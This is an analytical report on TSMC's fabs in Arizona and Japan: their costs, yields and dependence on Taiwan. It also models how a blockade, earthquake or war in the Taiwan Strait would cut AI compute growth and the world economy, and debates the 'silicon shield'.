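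A simplified example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a wafer costs $100 to make in Taiwan, with $70 for equipment, $2 for labour and the other $28 split, by assumption, into $10 for the building and $18 for everything else. If labour costs three times as much in Arizona and the building one and a half times as much, the wafer costs $109. If the building instead costs two and a half times as much (150% more), the wafer costs $119. TechInsights' result is therefore more plausible if Chang's figure means one and a half times the Taiwanese cost.

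Patel and colleagues, who consider construction and operation together, say some items cost many times more in Arizona. They also report that the young fab's profit fell from about $140 million in one quarter of 2025 to $1.4 million in the next, after a fault at an outside gas supplier sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers.

TSMC's own figures suggest that the overseas fabs reduce its gross margin more than TechInsights' estimate implies. 张 reports that in October 2026 the company said the fabs would lower its gross margin by nearly two percentage points that year, and by three to four points over the next several years as more American fabs start up. With a gross margin of about 66%, TSMC spends roughly 34 cents on production for every dollar of sales. If the overseas fabs brought in a tenth of sales and their costs were 10% higher, gross margin would fall by only about a third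 of a point.

Much of the difference probably comes from start-up costs. A new fab bears the full cost of its machines before it makes enough working chips to spread that cost over. Kumamoto's older nodes may also be less profitable than leading-edge ones. TechInsights' figure is best read as the cost of a wafer in a fab that is already running well.

Arizona's yields have been better than Chang's warning would suggest. In October 2024 the head of the Arizona operation said its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues caution that TSMC had already spent more than two years perfecting the process in Taiwan, and that Arizona was mostly making small chips for Apple and AMD, while the fab in Tainan was making Nvidia GPUs about eight times as large. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. With one fatal defect per 10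 square centimetres, about 90% of the small chips would work, but only about 45% of the large ones.

Chang was right that America is more expensive, but a fab that can make a profit and match Taiwan's yields is not futile. Whether its chips can compete on price is still unknown. TSMC cannot meet demand anywhere, so customers will take Arizona's wafers even if they cost more.

### The fabs in late 2026

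The second Arizona fab is due to start in 2027, slightly earlier than the 2028 target TSMC still had in April 2024. TSMC had intended to produce N2 at the third fab before the end of the decade, but said in October 2025 that it would move faster, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. In early 2026 it was applying for permits for a fourth fab and an advanced packaging plant, and had bought a second large plot nearby, according to remarks reproduced on SemiWiki. The $100 billion it added in July is for "four or more" further plants, including packaging.

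Plans for Kumamoto's second fab have changed more. In December 2025 Patel and colleagues expected it to use a 7-nanometre-class process. In February 2026 Wei announced that it would make N3 chips instead, and local media put the investment at $17 billion, according to a Reuters report posted on SemiWiki.

| Site | Process | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, fab 1 | N4 | In volume production |
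| Arizona, fab 2 | N3 | Building finished, machines going in; production from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, fab 3 | N2 and later | Under construction; production before 2030 |
| Arizona, later plants | N2 and later, plus advanced packaging | No firm schedule for most |
| Kumamoto, fab 1 | 40 to 12 nanometres | In production; adding capacity for image sensors |
| Kumamoto, fab 2 | N3 | Production from 2028 |

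Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that TSMC built its overseas fabs mainly to satisfy governments. That fits the early projects, but demand for AI chips explains more of the recent expansion. According to TrendForce, TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it made an exception for N3 because of AI demand. It initially planned three new N3 fabs, one each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

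At the end of 2025, Taiwan still had more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity and 87% of its staff. TSMC's revenue figures by node don't list Arizona separately, but they set an upper limit on its share. Arizona makes only N4, which TSMC counts as part of N5, and N5 brought in 28% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Arizona's share must be well below that because Taiwan makes N5 chips too.

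The overseas share should grow. TSMC plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, 张 reports, so about 30% of the new plants would be overseas, compared with less than 10% of capacity in 2025. (三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) gives the worldwide total as nearly 25, more than the sum of these figures.) But TSMC also expects to more than double its N2 capacity in 2027, and the N2 fabs now increasing production are in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan. The fabs in Arizona and Japan will reduce Taiwan's share of chips, but the world could still depend on more Taiwanese chips in 2028 than it does now.

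### What still ties them to Taiwan

TSMC has said it wants an "independent" cluster of fabs in Arizona, but for now the site depends on Taiwan for research, experienced staff and many supplies. TSMC's research centre is in Hsinchu, in a science park with at least 189 chip companies. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, says the company can get anything it needs in Taiwan within an hour. Patel and colleagues report that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have not set up in Arizona. TechSoda's *Inside TSMC's $265 Billion US Chip Gambit*, the notes to a podcast, claims that only about 100 of TSMC's roughly 3,000 suppliers can afford to move, though that figure is hard to check.

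People may be harder to replace than supplies. Jon Y told Stratechery that even managers in TSMC's lithography section do not know how their machines work and depend on the equipment maker or TSMC's researchers for instructions on using them. He said the American fabs would have some value without Taiwan because so many Taiwanese people work there. That helps Arizona in the short term, but Taiwan has a limited number of engineers who can start up a foreign fab.

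Taiwan also gets the newest nodes first. N2 went into volume production there in late 2025, when Arizona was making N4. By the time Arizona starts making N3, Taiwan will have been making N2 for nearly two years. Kumamoto's N3 fab should open in 2028, when TSMC plans to start making A14, the node after N2. TechPowerUp reports that Taiwan will still be making more advanced chips than Arizona when Arizona's third fab opens.

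This lag is partly practical, since a new process is easiest to fix near the people who developed it. Focus Taiwan reported in April 2026 that Taiwan's government had approved TSMC's new plan for Kumamoto, so the government is at least reviewing which nodes go abroad. Some Taiwanese worry that moving advanced technology overseas will weaken the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips helps protect the island. The planned dates would keep the foreign fabs one or two generations behind.

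For AI accelerators, packaging is the most immediate problem. TSMC said in July 2026 that a shortage of advanced packaging was limiting its customers' growth. According to TechSoda, TSMC is building three advanced packaging plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan. Its first in Arizona was still at the permit stage in early 2026. Making wafers in Arizona does little to protect the supply of AI chips if the wafers have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

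Wei said he welcomed EMIB-T, Intel's competing packaging method, because it would let customers use more of TSMC's wafers. If Intel can package chips from those wafers in large numbers outside Taiwan, it could reduce dependence on the island sooner than another Arizona fab would.

### Would Arizona be obsolete in two years?

In January 2025 Ben Thompson asked Jon Y whether the American fabs were a real second source or would lose most of their value if TSMC's operations in Taiwan stopped. Jon Y said there was a "very viable argument" that without research from Hsinchu, the fabs would stop being commercially viable within two years. He added that in such a crisis "all the assumptions should be reconsidered."

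The argument assumes that a fab without new research is stuck with its current process. Its competitors then move to the next node, customers follow them, and the fab no longer earns enough to justify its costs. A new node used to take about two years.

TSMC's sales suggest that two years is too short. By late 2026, N4 had been in volume production for more than four years, yet third-quarter sales of the N5 family, which includes N4, hardly changed, because total revenue grew by 16% while the family's share fell. Even the older N7 brought in a tenth of wafer revenue. TSMC keeps improving its processes and can move machines between nodes, which isolated fabs in Arizona could not do as easily. Still, its sales show that customers keep buying chips from a node long after a better one arrives.

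A process that stopped improving would also still make useful AI chips. TSMC says A14 will use 25–30% less power than N2 at the same speed and fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. A chip made on N2 would therefore need about 33–43% more power to do the same work. That would be a serious disadvantage if data centre operators could buy the newer chip, but a much smaller one if nobody could make it in quantity.

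Jon Y's two-year estimate is about commercial viability, which depends on what competitors can offer. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the Arizona fabs' main competitors at the leading edge would be Samsung and Intel, and customers would probably pay far more for Arizona's wafers than they do today. Governments might also keep the Arizona fabs running at a loss.

The Arizona fab would still have to keep its machines working and its yields high without help from Hsinchu. The equipment makers could do some of this work, since the main ones are based outside Taiwan. But the contaminated gas in 2025 showed that a single supply problem can wipe out almost a quarter's profit. If the isolated fab failed within two years, the cause would more likely be maintenance, materials or packaging than the age of its process.

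## What a Taiwan Strait crisis would do to the supply of AI chips

Jon Y has spoken briefly about how a conflict could stop TSMC's work in Taiwan. In August 2023 he said on the Hear This Idea podcast that in any conflict TSMC is "the first thing to get blown up." In an undated interview with Asian Century Stocks, probably from mid-2024, he said any conflict would destroy the fabs, "if not physically then in other ways." In October 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel that people focus too much on leading-edge chips. He said Taiwan's production of older chips would stop too, and then "you're not going to get your fridge" or your car.

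He does not predict whether a war will happen. He told Asian Century Stocks that living in Taiwan means accepting one very large risk, which has existed for 75 years, in return for very few everyday risks such as petty crime.

The timeline in the October 2024 conversation came mostly from Dylan Patel. He expected a stock market crash on the first day and a rush to build new fabs within a couple of weeks. After six months, he thought, chips for new cars would have run out or gone to the military. He said the six or seven biggest technology companies made up 60–75% of the S&P 500, which is far too high. Bloomberg Economics (2026), in a study of a conflict over Taiwan, puts the share of the largest ones at just over 30%.

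### Fridges, cars and older chips

Dylan Patel also said that Taiwan makes 80% of the world's 28-nanometre chips. These include microcontrollers and the chips that drive displays, so a computer maker could have a processor and still be unable to build a laptop.

Other estimates for older chips are much lower than Patel's 80%. Bloomberg Economics calculates that losing Taiwan would cut the world's supply of less advanced logic chips by 31%, and the research firm Rhodium Group puts Taiwan's share at a third to a half. Neither figure is for 28-nanometre chips alone, and Taiwan's share of those may be higher. But Patel gave no source for his figure, and it is probably too high.

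Jon Y's point holds even at a third, because a product usually needs all of its chips. Taiwan supplies only about 18% of carmakers' chips, according to Bloomberg Economics, but in its model a blockade cuts output of cars and home electronics by 30%. Cars and fridges would be in severely short supply, though production wouldn't stop completely. The chip shortage would also affect AI, since AI servers contain trailing-edge chips too.

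### Earthquake, blockade and war

An earthquake can break machines and ruin the wafers inside them, but the engineers stay, and suppliers can fly in parts. After a magnitude-7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC said more than 70% of its machines had recovered within ten hours. That earthquake struck near the east coast, and the main fabs are in the west. An earthquake directly under Hsinchu or Tainan could do far more damage, and equipment makers could not replace hundreds of machines at once.

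A blockade would cut off supplies the fabs need, even if the fabs themselves were undamaged. Taiwan imports 97% of its energy, according to Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026). Its reserves of liquefied natural gas last 11 days, the Taipei Times reported in March 2026, and gas fuels more than 40% of its power plants. CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* puts its coal reserves at 40 days.

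The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 gave Taiwan a mild version of this problem. Qatar had supplied about a third of Taiwan's natural gas. Iranian attacks on Qatar's Ras Laffan complex also cut off about 14% of the world's helium, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026). Fabs use helium to cool wafers, and Taiwan had no stockpile. Its chip industry association asked the government to build one, Tom's Hardware reported. Even so, the government never asked people to use less energy, and TSMC's revenue rose by 16% between the second and third quarters.

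Taiwan got through partly because it could buy gas elsewhere, which it could not do under a full blockade. Simorre (2026), in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, expects Taiwan to respond by buying more American gas and reviving nuclear power. A blockade would stop American gas too. Nuclear power would help more, because a reactor can run for over a year on one load of fuel, but Taiwan closed its last nuclear plant in 2025.

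Power cuts would probably fall at first on households and less valuable factories rather than on the fabs, according to Oxford Economics' *Silicon’s Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026). By Jon Y's 2023 estimate, TSMC used only 7–8% of Taiwan's energy, so rationing could keep it running well beyond 11 days. It would still run short of imported materials, such as helium and Japanese photoresist. A complete air and sea blockade would stop exports from the first day, even if the fabs kept working.

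China could also choose something looser, such as making every ship pass a Chinese customs inspection. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) describes an exercise in which European officials faced a halving of Taiwan's chip exports. They thought their economies would cope until the delegates representing Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on US military support. American AI companies might therefore lose much less than everyone else in a partial blockade.

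War would add physical damage. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industry, and Bloomberg Economics thinks even precise strikes might hit fabs. Cyberattacks could cut the fabs' power and water, and engineers might not come to work. This fits what Jon Y said in 2024 better than what he said in 2023. The fabs would probably stop running early in a war, but China would not necessarily aim at them first.

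### Why a captured fab would be hard to run

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they need constant contact with suppliers of materials, spare parts and software in Europe, Japan and America. Liu had an obvious reason to discourage an invasion, but his claim fits Jon Y's account of how heavily TSMC's lithography managers rely on outside help. ASML and the American toolmakers would almost certainly withdraw their staff, and many Taiwanese engineers would flee or refuse to cooperate.

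China would also have to find something for the fabs to make, because Nvidia and Apple would stop sending their designs. Huawei could supply designs, but making those chips would still require a working process.

Older fabs would be easier to restart. They do not need EUV machines, and China has people who know how TSMC works. Dylan Patel said in 2024 that many of the best senior staff at SMIC, China's largest foundry, came from TSMC. One of them is Liang Mong-song, who worked at Samsung before joining SMIC. China might eventually get useful trailing-edge production out of captured fabs, but it is unlikely to get many leading-edge AI chips.

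### How much compute AI would lose

AI accelerators already in data centres would keep working, so existing AI services would not shut down for lack of new chips, but growth in AI computing power would stop. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Suppose the total stock of AI compute grows at that rate. If the stock today is 1, it should be 2.5 in a year, and 1.5 of that will come from new chips. Now suppose Taiwan's production stops for the whole year, and let s be the share of new compute that other places make. The stock at the end of the year, as a fraction of what it would have been, is:

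(1 + 1.5s) / 2.5

If nobody else makes any, s is 0 and the world has 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. If a tenth comes from elsewhere, it has 46%. If a partial blockade only halves supply, it has 70%.

If supply from Taiwan stopped completely, s, the share of AI chip supply that would remain, would probably be about a tenth at most. TSMC has more than 90% of foundry capacity for AI chips, and its Arizona wafers still depend on packaging in Taiwan. In an early 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel estimated that without Taiwan the world would add 10 or 20 gigawatts of AI compute a year by the end of the decade instead of hundreds. If "hundreds" means 200, s is between 5 and 10%. A war could lower it further, because Samsung's main fabs and most of the memory for AI accelerators are in South Korea, whose ports would also be at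 risk.

The formula assumes that the stock grows as fast as sales, that no chips wear out, and that demand would have kept growing. It also leaves out inventories. If companies held three months' supply of new accelerators outside Taiwan, the 40% would become 50%. They are unlikely to hold that much while TSMC cannot meet demand.

For a longer halt, the 2.5 in this calculation is multiplied by another 2.5 for each extra year. The last column assumes that production elsewhere also grows 2.5-fold a year.

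| Length of halt | Compute left if nothing comes from elsewhere | Compute left if a tenth comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 46% |
| 2 years | 16% | 24% |
| 3 years | 6% | 16% |

A short blockade might set production back by only months, if the fabs kept their power and staff. Replacing destroyed fabs would take longer. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. That figure was for building with Taiwan's engineers and suppliers available. Patel pointed out that chipmaking machines also contain chips from Taiwan. He also doubted that flying TSMC's engineers out would solve the problem, since even with their know-how they would need years to rebuild the capacity.

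AI could still improve during a halt. Patel said GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, was better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so the same Nvidia H100 could do more useful work. He had also seen AI companies pay up to $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. If new chips stopped arriving, owners would run old ones longer and charge more for them. AI companies would have to choose between training new models and serving existing customers.

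### What a conflict would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world GDP. US GDP would fall by 6.6%, China's by 11% and South Korea's by 23%. The estimate combines damage from chip shortages, lost trade and falling markets.

In the model, industries that use chips cut output in line with chip supply. In a war, makers of advanced electronics outside China lose 75% of their production and other chip-using industries lose 65%. Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, then show how the damage spreads, for example from carmakers to steelmakers. The model also assumes that all trade between the United States and China stops, that tariffs are added between China and America's allies, and that some Asian port capacity closes. Where an industry loses both chips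 and export orders, only the larger loss counts. The model also includes a jump in market volatility about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Several of these assumptions could be wrong. The study treats a few months of fighting as plausible but calculates the effects over a year. It leaves out Chinese bans on exports of critical minerals, and it may understate a crash in AI stocks. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15% of world GDP. The model probably understates the damage to AI, because it puts Taiwan's share of advanced logic chips at 62%, well below its share of AI chips.

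In June 2026 Leonard gave newer Bloomberg figures, in which world GDP falls by just over 8% and the United States and China lose about 7% each. Estimates for a blockade differ more. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) cites a Bloomberg forecast of 5%, while the Institute for Economics and Peace, on its website Vision of Humanity, estimates 2.8%, or $2.7 trillion. Raymond Greene, who heads the de facto American embassy in Taipei, said the cost of a conflict could exceed that of the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026). His statement is best read as a diplomat's warning, since the published models measure lost output in a single year.

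### Does the silicon shield work?

Jon Y told the podcast Hear This Idea that people should take TSMC "out of the equation" as a geopolitical bargaining chip, since it would not survive a conflict. This is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to get the fabs, or that America could save them by fighting. It is a weaker argument against the idea that the fabs deter war. If everyone knows that a war would destroy the fabs, anyone who needs them has a reason to avoid war.

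Ben Thompson defended that version of the shield in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* in February 2025. He wrote that China has a strong incentive to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC's chips. He worried that American export controls were removing that incentive, because Huawei could no longer use TSMC and was learning to manage with SMIC, while American AI companies depended on Taiwan more than ever.

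TSMC's importance may help deter China from invading, but Taiwan's safety has never depended on it alone. China has a lot to lose that has nothing to do with TSMC. About $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, including a third of the country's imports, according to a CSIS report described in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). China also has to consider that America might intervene and that an invasion might fail. And it refrained from invading for decades before TSMC became a world leader.

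### Could American AI give China a reason to attack?

In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (January 2026), Thompson argued that if the United States alone had AI powerful enough to give it an unbeatable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. He therefore wants the United States to sell Nvidia chips to China and let Chinese companies use TSMC, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs.

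One problem with this argument is timing, because missiles aimed at Taiwan would not damage the accelerators already in American data centres. If America's lead were already decisive, the attack would come too late, and if it were not, China would probably be starting a war to prevent something that might never happen. Patel's 2026 interview offers Thompson some support. Without Taiwan, Patel said, China would have a more complete chip supply chain than the rest of the world, so it might hope to catch up while American growth stalled.

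A stronger objection is that a missile attack on TSMC could bring sanctions and war without giving China control of Taiwan. Exports make up 20% of China's GDP, compared with 10% of America's. According to a report described by the Taipei Times (2026), a conflict could bring near-total trade embargoes and even a coup. To order an attack, China's leaders would have to fear American AI more than these consequences.

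Thompson accepts that his plan would speed up Chinese AI in exchange for making China depend on Taiwan again. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling advanced chips to China because they could help its military. The dependence Thompson wants might also be temporary, since China is already spending heavily to make its own chips and could continue while buying from TSMC. It might stop depending on Taiwan once SMIC caught up, and it would have had better AI chips in the meantime.
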